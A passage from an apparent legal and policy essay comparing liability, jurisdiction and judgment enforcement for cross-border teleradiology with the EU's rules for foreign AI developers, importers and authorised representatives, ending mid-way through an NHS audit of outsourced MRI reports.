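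The most useful recent decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Cox v. Gritman Medical Center* (2026). Susan Cox lived in Washington state and for six years saw Patricia Marciano, a doctor just across the border in Idaho. Marciano sent her prescriptions, including opioids, to Washington pharmacies, and Cox died of an overdose in 2022. The court let Cox's family sue in Washington. *Wright* still protects a doctor who sends an occasional prescription, but Marciano had sent them repeatedly to a patient she knew lived in Washington. She had also followed Washington's rules on electronic prescriptions, which the court counted as a sign that she wanted the benefit of doing business there.

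By that reasoning, a radiologist in Sydney who holds an Ohio licence and regularly reads scans for an Ohio hospital has a stronger connection to Ohio than Marciano had to Washington. The licence therefore helps a patient who sues as well as one who complains to the medical board. However, these cases all involved doctors in other American states, and in 1987 the Supreme Court told judges to give significant weight to the burden on a defendant who must answer in a foreign country's courts. A radiologist who had obtained the licence and taken the work would struggle to persuade a judge that this burden was unfair. Someone in Bangalore who drafted a report for an American colleague to sign might have a stronger argument.

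AI developers have raised similar objections. When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in Ontario, OpenAI argued that it had trained its models elsewhere and that the dispute belonged in the United States. In November 2025 the Ontario Superior Court ruled that it could hear the case, relying partly on OpenAI's business in the province. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, and OpenAI argued that the court lacked jurisdiction because the company had no office or servers in India. These are copyright disputes, but an injured patient would face the same objection. If serving local customers is enough to give a country's courts jurisdiction, a developer cannot avoid those courts by keeping its computers elsewhere.

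EU rules let a patient sue a defendant based in a member state either in that state or where the harm occurred. A patient in Lisbon can therefore sue a Finnish radiologist in Portugal, even though a complaint to the regulator has to go to Finland. Consumers can also sue a company from outside the EU in their home courts if it directs its business to their country. That would help someone who relied on a chatbot under a consumer contract, but not a patient whose hospital used the chatbot.

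### Which country's law applies

Marciano argued that a trial in Washington would be unfair because Washington law protects doctors less than Idaho law does. The Ninth Circuit answered that the place of trial and the governing law are separate questions. Cox's family won the right to a hearing in Washington, but the courts there apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which could be Idaho.

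Courts in every EU country except Denmark have a more predictable rule. Under the Rome II regulation, which has applied since 2009, injury claims are normally governed by the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the mistake was made. The main exceptions are when the patient and the defendant live in the same country, and when the dispute is much more closely connected to another country, for example through an existing contract.

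When a radiologist in Helsinki misreads a scan from Lisbon, Finland regulates the reading but Portuguese law decides the claim for damages. The 2011 directive that made the doctor's country responsible for regulating telemedicine did not change the rules on lawsuits. A Portuguese judge can still take Finnish professional standards into account when deciding whether the radiologist was careful. The governing law matters to both sides because it sets the amount of compensation, the time limits and what the patient has to prove.

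Rome II has a separate rule for defective products. If the developer marketed the product in the patient's home country, that country's law applies. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen sales there can insist on its own country's law instead. A company that blocks European customers would have a good argument under this exception, unless it knows they use its product anyway.

Copyright law, by contrast, generally covers only copying done within the country, wherever the harm is felt. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator. Stability is a British company, so there was little doubt that an English court could hear the claim. But Getty abandoned its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. A person injured by an AI system in Britain would not usually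 face that problem, since the injury would be in Britain.

### Collecting the money

Moore and colleagues, writing for the American College of Radiology's task force, reported legal advice that there was no way to guarantee enforcement of an American judgment against a doctor abroad unless the doctor agreed to it or travelled to the United States. They added that extraditing a suspect in an ordinary criminal case was already difficult, and that collecting a civil debt would be harder. They advised practices to establish in advance who insured the doctor reading the scans and which country's courts would hear any claim.

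Australian law supports the warning. Australia's statute for enforcing foreign judgments covers only listed courts, and American courts are not on the list, so the Ohio patient would have to rely on judge-made law. She would need a final judgment for a fixed sum and proof that the radiologist had been present in the court's territory or had accepted its authority, for example by arguing the merits there. A radiologist who stayed in Sydney and ignored the lawsuit would have done neither. Some Australian judges have accepted active citizenship of the foreign country as a sufficient link, which might have covered Nighthawk's radiologists, who were typically Americans.

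An Ohio court could therefore properly hear the case under American law and still issue a judgment that cannot be enforced in Sydney. The patient could sue in Australia instead, but she would have to pursue a case on the other side of the world about what happened in an Ohio emergency room.

Countries that join the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention agree to enforce one another's civil judgments if the case meets certain conditions. The treaty took effect on 1 September 2023, according to the status table in *Convention of 2 July 2019*, published by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), which drafted it. The *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026) for March counts 33 members, most of them EU countries. That total includes Andorra, where the treaty was not yet in force. The United States signed in March 2022, but the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Convention on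 the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, shows no American ratification, so the treaty does not cover an Ohio judgment.

American ratification of the treaty might not help the patient. Britain reproduced the treaty's text in *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024). Under Article 5(1)(j), a judgment about physical injury qualifies if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sits. The radiologist misread the scan in Sydney, so an Ohio judgment would not qualify under that article even if both countries had joined. It could still qualify on another ground, for instance if the radiologist had defended the case in Ohio without objecting to the court's authority.

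The treaty also excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which account for many of the claims people have brought against AI companies so far. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He didn't sue, but if he had won in Australia, the treaty would not have helped him collect in California.

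All this had hardly been tested in practice when the task force asked malpractice insurers about it. An insurer in Washington state had received no claims over international teleradiology and was reluctant to deal with any. Several doctor-owned insurers had seen few or none. In 2003 the trade was only a few years old, and malpractice claims take years to arrive, so the lack of claims was weak evidence that overseas reading was safe.

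If courts at home have no jurisdiction over a foreign provider, it is more likely that someone at home pays. Nyberg and Lanzieri (2007), in *American Diagnostic Radiology Moves Offshore*, thought that providers abroad without American-licensed doctors might escape malpractice claims and leave hospitals with the liability. They also identify Wipro as the firm that could not get malpractice insurance for its "virtual residents", which would make it Firm B in Levy and Yu's study. If so, the insurers who refused to cover Firm B also spared its customers much of that risk.

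### What American claims records show

By 2024 there were enough teleradiology malpractice claims to study. Adam Schaffer and colleagues at Harvard Medical School searched a national database for malpractice claims made between January 2010 and March 2022 in which telemedicine was coded as a contributing factor. They read these to find the ones about teleradiology, then compared them with other claims in which radiology was mainly responsible. AuntMinnie's *Does teleradiology increase malpractice liability for radiologists?* gives the results.

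| | Teleradiology claims | Other radiology claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 135 | 3,474 |
| Patient died | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Closed with a payment | 58.5% | 40.8% |
| Median payment | $339,230 | $214,063 |
| Involved disease of the brain's blood vessels | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| Involved poor communication between providers | 25.9% | 12.6% |

All the differences were statistically significant. The median payment was 58% higher in teleradiology, and more of the claims ended in one.

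Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2026), in *Teleradiology and malpractice*, object that Schaffer's team did not match the cases by type of scan, time of day, urgency or subspecialty. Remote readers mostly cover emergencies at night, when patients are sicker and hospital staff harder to reach. A stroke misread at 3 a.m. is likely to lead to a large claim wherever the radiologist is. Alhasan and colleagues also blame pressure to work fast, citing a $15.5 million verdict against a teleradiologist who read two CT scans in five minutes and missed a broken neck, leaving the patient paralysed.

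They have an interest in the matter, since Alhasan is a consultant at Teleradiology Solutions and another of them, Arjun Kalyanpur, co-founded it. The criticism is still sound, and it makes the gap in deaths very hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that remote reading is as safe as reading on site. The communication figure also needs care, because a claim was included in the teleradiology group only if someone had coded telemedicine as a contributing factor, and coders may have done that more readily when the hospital and the reader had failed to talk to each other.

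The study counted only claims, so it does not show how often a remote read leads to one. The database covers about 30% of American claims, and the published comparison does not separate readers abroad from readers in the United States. The study is good evidence that patients can win money over teleradiology in the United States, but it does not show whether anyone has collected from a reader in another country.

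### A bleed missed in Sydney

Suppose the radiologist in Sydney works for a reading company in Idaho and holds an Ohio licence, privileges at the Ohio hospital and malpractice insurance. At two in the morning Ohio time, the radiologist reports that a CT scan shows no bleed, and the emergency doctor sends the patient home. A local radiologist spots the bleed during the final read, but by then the patient has permanent brain damage.

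| Whom she can sue | Where | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist in Sydney | Ohio | The radiologist's malpractice insurer |
| Reading company in Idaho | Ohio | The company or its insurer |
| Hospital | Ohio | The hospital's insurer |
| Emergency doctor | Ohio | The doctor's malpractice insurer |

An Ohio court would very probably apply Ohio law, since the patient, the hospital and the injury are all there. She still has to prove that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed and that earlier treatment would have helped. The reading company will argue that it is not responsible for its radiologists' mistakes because they are independent contractors. She can reply that the company recruited the radiologist, assigned the scan and sent the report. Her case against the hospital is stronger if it skipped its own checks on the radiologist.

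If she wins against the reading company, she can collect in Idaho, because the American constitution requires states to honour one another's judgments. If she wins against the radiologist, the insurer should pay, so she would not need to enforce the judgment in Australia.

The insurance is the weak point, because it may not cover the award. Moore and colleagues noted that insurers may require doctors to help defend themselves, so a radiologist in Sydney who refuses to cooperate could put the cover at risk. A policy can also lapse, or the award can exceed its limit. The patient would then depend on the company and the hospital, and would need an Australian court only if both escaped liability or could not pay. Hospitals in 2003 could get much of this protection by buying from an American company that guaranteed its doctors' insurance and accepted the jurisdiction of American courts.

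### The same bleed, missed by software

Now suppose the patient is in Lisbon, at a hospital that uses AI software to look for bleeds. A company in California developed the software, sells it directly to the hospital, and runs it on computers rented from a cloud company in Ireland. The software misses the patient's bleed, a hospital radiologist looks at the scan quickly and agrees that there is none, and the patient goes home.

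The patient can sue the hospital in Lisbon for careless treatment, and the hospital or its insurer pays if she wins. She may find it hard to prove carelessness if the radiologist checked the scan in the normal way and the software was properly certified. She does not have to prove carelessness in a claim against the developer, because EU law makes developers strictly liable for defective products.

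That rule dates from a 1985 directive, and lawyers argued for years over whether it covered software sold without a physical object. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, settles this by expressly counting software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or over the internet. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. An older version of the Lisbon software would stay under the 1985 rules unless the developer later modified it substantially.

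The directive also gives the patient someone to sue inside the EU when the developer is outside it.

| Who is liable | When |
|---|---|
| Developer (the "manufacturer") | Always, wherever it is based |
| Maker of a component, such as a model built into the software | When the component made the product defective and the manufacturer controlled its inclusion |
| Importer, the business that puts a foreign product on the EU market | When the developer is outside the EU |
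| Authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that the developer appoints to deal with regulators | When the developer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment company that stores, packs or ships the product | When the developer is outside the EU and there is no importer or representative inside it |
| Distributor | When the patient can identify nobody above who is based in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one within a month of her asking |
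| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, but only if consumers would take the marketplace for the seller or the seller's controller |

Importers and representatives are liable alongside the developer, so the patient can claim the full amount from any of them without first suing the developer in California.

The Californian company sells directly to the hospital, so there may be no importer. EU medical device law still requires the company to have a representative. Suppose it has appointed a small firm in Germany.

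| Whom she can sue | Where | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Lisbon | The hospital or its insurer, if the staff were careless |
| Representative in Germany | Lisbon or Germany | The representative or its insurer, if the software was defective |
| Developer in California | Lisbon or California | The developer or its insurer, if the software was defective and the policy does not exclude AI |
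| Cloud company in Ireland | Lisbon or Ireland | Nobody, unless a fault in the hosting caused the error |

The representative is the most useful defendant. The harm occurred in Portugal, so a court in Lisbon can hear the claim, and Germany must enforce the judgment almost as if a German court had issued it. The representative can then try to recover the money from the developer. This leaves the representative, rather than the patient, with the problem of collecting in another country, which it is better placed to handle because it could negotiate a guarantee before accepting the job.

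But the directive doesn't require representatives to have insurance. A small firm that represents dozens of foreign developers could go bankrupt after a claim for one serious brain injury, and the patient would again have to pursue the developer. That might still succeed, because California enforces many foreign money judgments under its own statute. The developer could object that the Portuguese court had no fair basis for hearing the case, but that would be a weak objection from a company that sold its software to a hospital in Lisbon.

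The computers in Ireland hardly matter, because they don't make Irish law apply, and renting them out doesn't make the cloud company a fulfilment company, a term that covers people who handle goods. If the developer owned the computers instead of renting them, a creditor could at least try to seize them.

### Proving that the software was defective

One missed bleed does not prove that the software is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and no hospital expects software to find every bleed. The developer will point out that it published the miss rate. The patient's one useful reply is that the directive tells courts to take account of a product's failure to prevent harm if preventing harm is its whole purpose.

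She will need the developer's test results and records to proceed. Under the directive, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

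A patient suing an AI developer needs this kind of help because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it tested the software and what errors the software makes. It is less clear how well this works against a representative, which only has to disclose what it has. The training data and error logs are probably in California. A patient who chooses a defendant only because it is easy to collect from in Germany may end up with the one that has the least evidence. Suing both avoids the problem if the developer takes part. If the developer refuses to hand over its records, the presumption of a defect applies at least to the developer.

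The directive may not cover some AI services. It applies to products, so a foreign company that ran its own software on the Lisbon scans and returned finished reports could argue that it had sold the hospital a reading service rather than a product. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a European firm builds a model supplied this way into a product it sells, the firm is liable for the model's defects. But if the Lisbon hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, there may be nobody to sue except the hospital.

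Outside Europe, patients often have no equivalent of the importer or representative to claim from. Tran describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical advice chatbot on an American firm's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American firm's is legally unsettled.

The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data. Someone whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a job or a loan cannot use it and needs a claim based on fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, with court-ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and a presumption, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw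 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected job applicant in Lisbon therefore has to rely on ordinary Portuguese procedure, without the new rights to evidence that the patient there has against the developer.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A patient can get through all of this and find that the company is insolvent. In the United States, a buyer can usually take over a bankrupt company's business free of old claims. The service can then continue under a new owner while the patient waits with the other creditors for a share of the sale proceeds.

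When a doctor is at fault, the doctor's insurer still has to pay even if the doctor is bankrupt. The new directive does not require AI developers to carry similar insurance. It does let member states use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money, for people who get nothing because the liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist.

Tran looks at compensation schemes for other risks, such as vaccine injury programmes and nuclear accident treaties. Nuclear operators are strictly liable, insurers share the first layer of the cost, and governments often cover the rest. A fund for AI injuries could pay the patient in Lisbon without anyone having to collect a debt in California. Tran doubts that governments will agree on an international fund while they are competing to lead in AI, and also sees a problem with using taxpayers' money to insure a private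 industry. A levy on developers would spare taxpayers, but a national government could collect it only from companies it had some way to compel.

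## Importers and local representatives who answer for a foreign provider

A government can collect a levy, demand records or enforce a judgment much more easily when the other party is in the country. So it can make someone at home answer for what a foreign provider does, instead of pursuing the provider. In 2006 Singapore made clinics that sent X-rays abroad responsible in this way. The EU's AI Act gives a version of this responsibility to importers and to foreign developers' authorised representatives.

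How much an importer or local representative helps depends on what it has to answer for. One that only keeps a file and forwards letters to the foreign provider is useful to a regulator but almost no help to someone the system has harmed.

### The clinic that sends the X-ray

Singapore's health ministry started with a trial in which two government-controlled polyclinics sent ordinary X-rays to an Indian firm. According to Levy and Yu, results came back the same day instead of after two weeks. The ministry also wanted to free radiologists in public hospitals for CT and MRI work.

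Local radiologists objected in the letters pages of the *Straits Times*. Shoen Low Choon Seng, a trainee, thought that if a radiologist in India misread a Singaporean's X-ray, the patient could not sue her in a Singapore court and the Singapore Medical Council could not censure her or bar her from practising. The Singapore Ministry of Health replied in *Teleradialogy Outsourcing Still Cheaper and Patients Benefit* (2006) that the healthcare group running the polyclinic was "legally accountable to its patients" for its X-ray reports, including those it outsourced. The ministry compared this to doctors who send tissue samples to pathologists overseas and remain accountable to their patients.

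The ministry's position was that the patient did not need to pursue the reader, because she could hold the healthcare group responsible. It did not claim that anyone in Singapore could hold the reader to account. This is a good answer on compensation, since a public healthcare group can pay and can't leave the country, but it leaves discipline largely unaddressed. The medical council had no authority over the reader, and the most Singapore could do was stop sending the reader X-rays.

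Another radiologist, Si-Hoe Cheng Kit, wrote that foreign readers should be as qualified as Singapore's own radiologists, and asked whether the Ministry of Health could ensure rigorous audits. The ministry's *Quality of Outsourced Radiology Assured* (2006) replied that the Private Hospitals and Medical Clinics Act already allowed local centres to send work only to foreign organisations accredited by an approved body. The local centre remained accountable to the ministry for the standard of the work and had to audit it regularly. It was therefore accountable to both its patients and its regulator for the same reading.

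Levy and Yu report instead that when the trial began, it was unclear whether Singapore's domestic regulations covered readings done abroad. They say the ministry's statements tightened the rules substantially, largely because radiologists had complained. Both accounts could be true if the Act already allowed these conditions but nobody had stated them explicitly.

The ministry appointed Singapore's College of Radiologists to judge whether the provider was suitable. The College visited the reading centre in Bangalore, noted that the American Joint Commission had accredited it, and tested the provider's proficiency. The ministry had an interest in a favourable result because it had started the trial and calculated that a radiologist on site would cost over $30 per X-ray in salary alone, much more than the polyclinic was paying in India. The College's members, if anything, had the opposite interest,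 since the Bangalore firm was doing work that they could have done. In a speech published by the Singapore Ministry of Health, the health minister acknowledged younger radiologists' worries about their careers. The College's approval is therefore better evidence of quality than the ministry's praise for the service. It also rested on a test of the work, which the American insurers who refused to cover Firm B do not seem to have asked for.

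Britain's health service had a similar arrangement by contract. In 2004 it agreed to pay a private company, Alliance Medical, £95 million over five years to take and interpret MRI scans. Alliance passed much of the reading to radiologists elsewhere in the EU, many of them in Belgium. Reports came back late, and Belgian and British radiologists used some terms differently, which caused misunderstandings. The health department could raise these problems with one company instead of dozens of Belgian doctors. Performance improved over time, and Alliance moved much of the work back to English-speaking radiologists.

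In both countries the local party chose the foreign reader, could stop using them, and could be expected to know something about radiology. European AI law requires less of its local parties.

### What an importer has to check

The AI Act's duties for importers cover high-risk systems and start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*. Before selling a system, the importer must verify that:

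- the developer has carried out the assessment that the Act requires;
- the developer has drawn up the technical documentation;
- the system carries the CE mark and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions;
- the developer has appointed an authorised representative.

The importer must put its own name and address on the system or its documents. It must keep the declaration, the instructions and any certificate for ten years, and it must give authorities the information they need on request. If it has good reason to think the system breaks the rules or someone has falsified the paperwork, it may not sell the system until the fault is corrected.

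All four checks concern paperwork, and an importer can complete them without running the system. This is partly excusable, because a software reseller may carry dozens of products and have no expertise in any of them, and the developer, sometimes with an outside body, has already done the assessment. But verifying that a document exists is much less thorough than what the College of Radiologists did in Bangalore.

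An importer can also take over all the developer's duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this happens to any business that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary AI system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original developer then no longer counts as the developer of that system, but it must give its successor documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing. Since the 2026 amendment, authorities can fine a developer that refuses.

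This is the nearest the AI Act comes to Singapore's rule, because a European firm that sells a foreign system as its own can't avoid responsibility by blaming the developer. However, a developer that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one doesn't have to help the firm that takes over its duties. Suppose a company in Madrid adapts an American chatbot to screen job applicants, against the chatbot's terms of use. The company then has all the duties of a developer but may know very little about the model. This is fair to the American developer, which cannot document every use its customers might think of. But if something goes wrong, the Spanish regulator can punish the Madrid company, which may be unable to explain why it happened.

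### What a representative signs up to

Customers buy much software directly from the developer over the internet, so it never passes through an importer. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, gives this as a reason for requiring representatives, so that "under all circumstances" someone in the Union can give authorities the information they need about a system.

A foreign developer must appoint a representative by written mandate before it puts a high-risk system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. The mandate must cover the tasks listed in the EU AI Act, and authorities can ask for a copy. One representative is enough for the whole Union. The European Commission's *Article 22* sets out the terms for high-risk systems, and Article 54 of the Act does the same for general-purpose models.

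| | High-risk systems (Article 22) | General-purpose models (Article 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Already |
| What the representative verifies | That the developer has drawn up the declaration and technical documentation and carried out the right assessment | That the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met all its duties for the model |
| What it keeps for ten years | The declaration, technical documentation, any certificate and the developer's contact details | The technical documentation, along with the developer's contact details |
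| What it gives authorities on request | Everything needed to show that the system complies, including usage logs that the developer controls | Everything needed to show that the developer complies |
| What it does if the developer breaks the rules | Ends the mandate and tells the authorities why | Ends the mandate and tells the Commission's AI Office why |

In both cases authorities may deal with the representative "in addition to or instead of" the developer, so a company in California can't insist that every question go to its head office.

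The representative for a general-purpose model has the harder job. Under Article 22, a representative checks that certain documents and procedures exist. Article 54 requires the representative to check that the developer has met its obligations, which for the most powerful models include adversarial testing that reflects the state of the art and adequate protection against theft. A small compliance firm in Brussels could not realistically judge that and would have to take the developer's word. A large developer can appoint its own European subsidiary, which can at least ask colleagues at the parent company.

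A representative may add little as a point of contact for developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), signatories already make contact details available so that the AI Office and companies building on their models can request documentation. The representative matters more for a smaller developer that has not signed and might ignore an email from the AI Office.

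The representative can also hand over only limited records. The ten-year rule covers documents about how the system was designed and assessed. The logs of what the system did in use may be with the operator, who has to keep them for at least six months. An investigator who asks about a rejected job application two years later might receive a complete technical file but no record of how the system treated the applicant. The representative may also learn of problems late. Operators who discover a serious incident must inform the developer, the importer or distributor, and the authorities, but the Act does not require them to inform the representative.

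A representative that has reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act must end the mandate at once and explain why to the authorities. This duty gives regulators a warning from someone who has seen the file, and it gives the developer a reason to keep its representative satisfied. But it also removes the local contact just when regulators need one, and Article 22 does not spell out who keeps the file after the representative leaves. Because the developer pays the representative, it loses a fee by reporting its client. Reading companies that vouched for their own radiologists under Medicare's credentialing rule had much the same conflict of interest.

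### A reading room with no representative

The AI Act's requirement to appoint a representative does not cover the arrangement that most resembles teleradiology, in which a foreign company sends only its system's results to Europe. The Act applies to such a company, but Article 22 binds only developers that make a high-risk system available on the Union market, and on its wording, sending results does not make the system available there. An operator abroad that runs somebody else's system has no duty to appoint a representative.

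Suppose an employer in Lisbon hires a firm in Bangalore to assess job applicants, and the firm uses its own AI system to do it. The employer could argue that it isn't the operator because it only reads the assessments and never runs the system. If that argument succeeded, nobody in Europe would have to keep any documents about the system, and the Portuguese authorities would have to contact the firm in Bangalore.

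Under Singapore's approach, the employer would be responsible for the assessments as if its own staff had made them. The EU could adopt the same rule by making anyone who outsources a high-risk decision responsible for how the contractor reaches it. The polyclinics had to audit the results of X-rays read in Bangalore even though they could not watch each reading. Employers could likewise be required to audit a contractor's assessments, though they would object that they cannot inspect its software.

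### When the developer appoints nobody

Under the Act, failing to appoint a representative is formal non-compliance. If the developer does not correct this, authorities must restrict or prohibit the system, according to Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing. Importers would be breaking the law by selling the system. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask the developer to comply and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

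Friedl adds that authorities may fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer might contest this because the clause Friedl cites penalises breaches of the "obligations of authorised representatives", while the obligation to appoint one belongs to the developer. It is also difficult to collect a fine from a company with no presence in the Union, a problem data protection authorities have faced for longer.

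A ban is the more dependable threat when the customers are local businesses. A hospital or bank in the EU is unlikely to keep using a prohibited system, because the authorities can reach the hospital or bank directly. A ban is less effective against a service that people use on their own phones, unless app stores or payment companies cooperate.

There is hardly any evidence yet on how many developers comply. Nobody can measure compliance with Articles 22 and 23 until they apply, but Article 54 already applies. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model complain if its developer has broken the rules, including the rule on representatives. These complaints may eventually show how common violations are, but a company that depends on a model has reason to hesitate before reporting its supplier.

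### A messenger or a defendant

In another version of the Lisbon example, the employer buys hiring software directly from an American company, which has appointed a small firm in Dublin as its representative. The software unfairly rejects the job applicant. Once the high-risk rules apply, she can ask the employer to explain the AI's part in the decision, and she can complain to the Portuguese authorities, who can demand the technical documentation from the Dublin firm. But the AI Act gives her no claim for compensation against that firm, which can show that it kept the file and answered every letter.

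A representative that mainly passes on messages but has some duties of its own is still better than a mere mailing address. If a high-risk system's representative neglects its tasks, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its own turnover, rather than the developer's. Representatives for general-purpose models have more demanding tasks, yet the EU AI Act's main list of fines for representatives cites only Article 22, which covers high-risk systems.

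If defective software had injured her, the same Dublin firm could be a defendant under the EU's new product liability rules. So a small firm can be responsible only for relaying messages about a hiring system but liable for injuries caused by a medical one, under what may be very similar mandates. Firms that take on this work should probably account for that liability when setting their fees.

The case for making every representative liable is that each would then have a reason to check its clients. A firm that could lose everything over a client's mistakes would want to see test results before signing and might refuse a careless developer. It would also ask for insurance or a guarantee.

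However, liability makes representatives expensive, and some would stop serving developers they could not assess, much as malpractice insurers turned down Firm B. A representative that only passes on messages risks little, so it can charge a fee that a small developer can afford.

### What the arrangement costs, and who can pay

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. These figures cover all of the Act's requirements, and a representative who mainly stores documents should account for a small part of them. But the representative's fee is largely fixed, so a developer with three European customers pays much the same as one with three hundred, and may decide that serving so few is not worthwhile.

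Yew and colleagues list keeping a system off the EU market as one lawful way companies might avoid the Act. They noted in 2025 that there was still little documentation of companies avoiding it in practice. It is therefore reasonable to worry that requiring representatives drives small developers out, and more so if representatives were liable, but there is no good data on whether it does.

The Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from appointing a representative if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, unless the model poses systemic risks. Without this exemption, a university lab in Brazil might have to hire a European firm before giving a model away. But the exemption also leaves Europeans with nobody local to ask about such a model unless a European business has built it into a product.

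A representative with no assets is harder to notice than a provider leaving the market, because the problem appears only when something goes wrong. Articles 22 and 54, like the product liability directive, do not require a representative to have insurance, so the cheapest way to comply may be to hire a firm with few assets and forty clients. If a fine or claim over one client bankrupted the firm, the other thirty-nine developers would lose their representative at once. The simplest remedy would be to require proof of insurance in proportion to the risk of the systems a firm represents, though some AI risks are hard to insure at any price.

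A country with a small market would find it harder to require a local representative. The EU can do so because developers want access to its 27 countries, and one appointment covers them all. If fifty smaller countries each required their own liable representative, many developers would leave most of them. Singapore avoided this by putting the duty on its own clinics, which could not leave. It could therefore set strict terms without requiring the Indian firm to appoint anyone, and the clinics that chose to send work abroad bore the cost of checking it. Any country whose hospitals, banks or employers buy foreign AI can do the same, but this does not help with chatbots that people use directly.

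## Audits and error rates: who checks the work

A clinic that is responsible for scans read abroad needs to know how good the readings are. At American hospitals that bought overnight reads, a local radiologist checked every scan by making the final read the next morning. England's National Health Service (NHS) had no such routine when it began sending large numbers of scans to foreign readers in 2004. Within months, doctors told newspapers that the results were late or wrong, and the government agreed to let outsiders assess a sample of the readings.

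How much an audit like this can find depends on the sample size and on whether anyone can make the provider show its work. The British record offers evidence on both.

### Sixteen weeks to find the radiologists

Alliance Medical's £95 million contract covered about 635,000 MRI scans over five years, or about £150 a scan, including the report. The company was to carry out 110,900 scans in the first year and 131,200 in each of the next four, using 12 mobile scanners, according to AuntMinnie (2004).

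The contract terms led Alliance to look abroad for radiologists. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Further comparison of the technical merit and quality of the reports* (2006), the service had to start 16 weeks after the award. Its staff had to come from outside the NHS, so that the contract added capacity instead of moving it around, and every radiologist had to be on the General Medical Council (GMC) specialist register. About 90% of British doctors worked for the NHS, so few radiologists in Britain met both conditions. Radiologists from other EU countries could join the register fairly easily.

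By February 2005 the scans were being read in Belgium, Spain and South Africa, and several hospitals had pulled out, according to a Yorkshire Post report quoted in SourceWatch's *Alliance Medical Ltd*. The use of readers in South Africa is puzzling because, according to the College, all reports at first had to come from within the EU, and later advice allowed other countries if the patient consented. Either the advice had already changed by February or some scans were sent outside the EU when they should not have been.

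Gill Markham, who chaired the British Medical Association's radiology subcommittee, called the contract "a complete disaster". Part of the objection was financial, since some NHS scanners stood idle. The Royal Bolton hospital could afford to run its own scanner for only six of ten weekly sessions, while it treated patients in one of the mobile units. *Health Secretary defends scanning contract against criticism from BMA* (Healthcare Market News, 2005) reported that John Reid, the health secretary, conceded "teething problems" but said that waiting times were falling sharply.

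The health department appointed the radiology professor Adrian Dixon as "Guardian" of the service. When the government announced the contract, Dixon had warned that many hospital scanners were not running at full capacity. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Annual Report and Accounts 2004-2005* (2005) records that 40% of the press queries the College received that year were about MRI.

### Three errors against two

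The College and the health department audited the service in January 2005 and again in November. For the second audit they collected scans and reports from a single week, 61 from Alliance and 49 from two NHS hospitals (a teaching hospital and a district general hospital). They had wanted 60 from each side, but the teaching hospital had done no scans of joints and limbs that week.

Four experienced radiologists reviewed the work, though not all of them saw every scan. They scored the images and each report's language and clinical opinion from 1 to 5, with 5 being the best.

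| | Alliance, January 2005 | Alliance, November 2005 | NHS hospitals, November 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from scan to report | 9.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Image quality | 3.69 | 4.17 | 4.13 |
| Language of report | 3.88 | 4.32 | 4.50 |
| Clinical opinion | 3.80 | 4.17 | 4.08 |

On this evidence, Alliance had caught up with the NHS in less than a year. It was faster and about as good on everything except language, where the gap was small. The College attributed the improvement in language to better feedback and more native English speakers, several of whom had trained in Britain but worked abroad.

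Average scores matter less to a patient than the chance of a serious mistake. The reviewers found three serious discrepancies in the 61 Alliance reports (4.9%) and two in the 49 NHS reports (4.1%). The College reasonably judged that these rates were probably well within normal practice, but they cannot show whether one service was safer than the other.

The difference between them is 0.8 of a percentage point. Its standard error, the usual measure of how much chance alone would move such a figure, is

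√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

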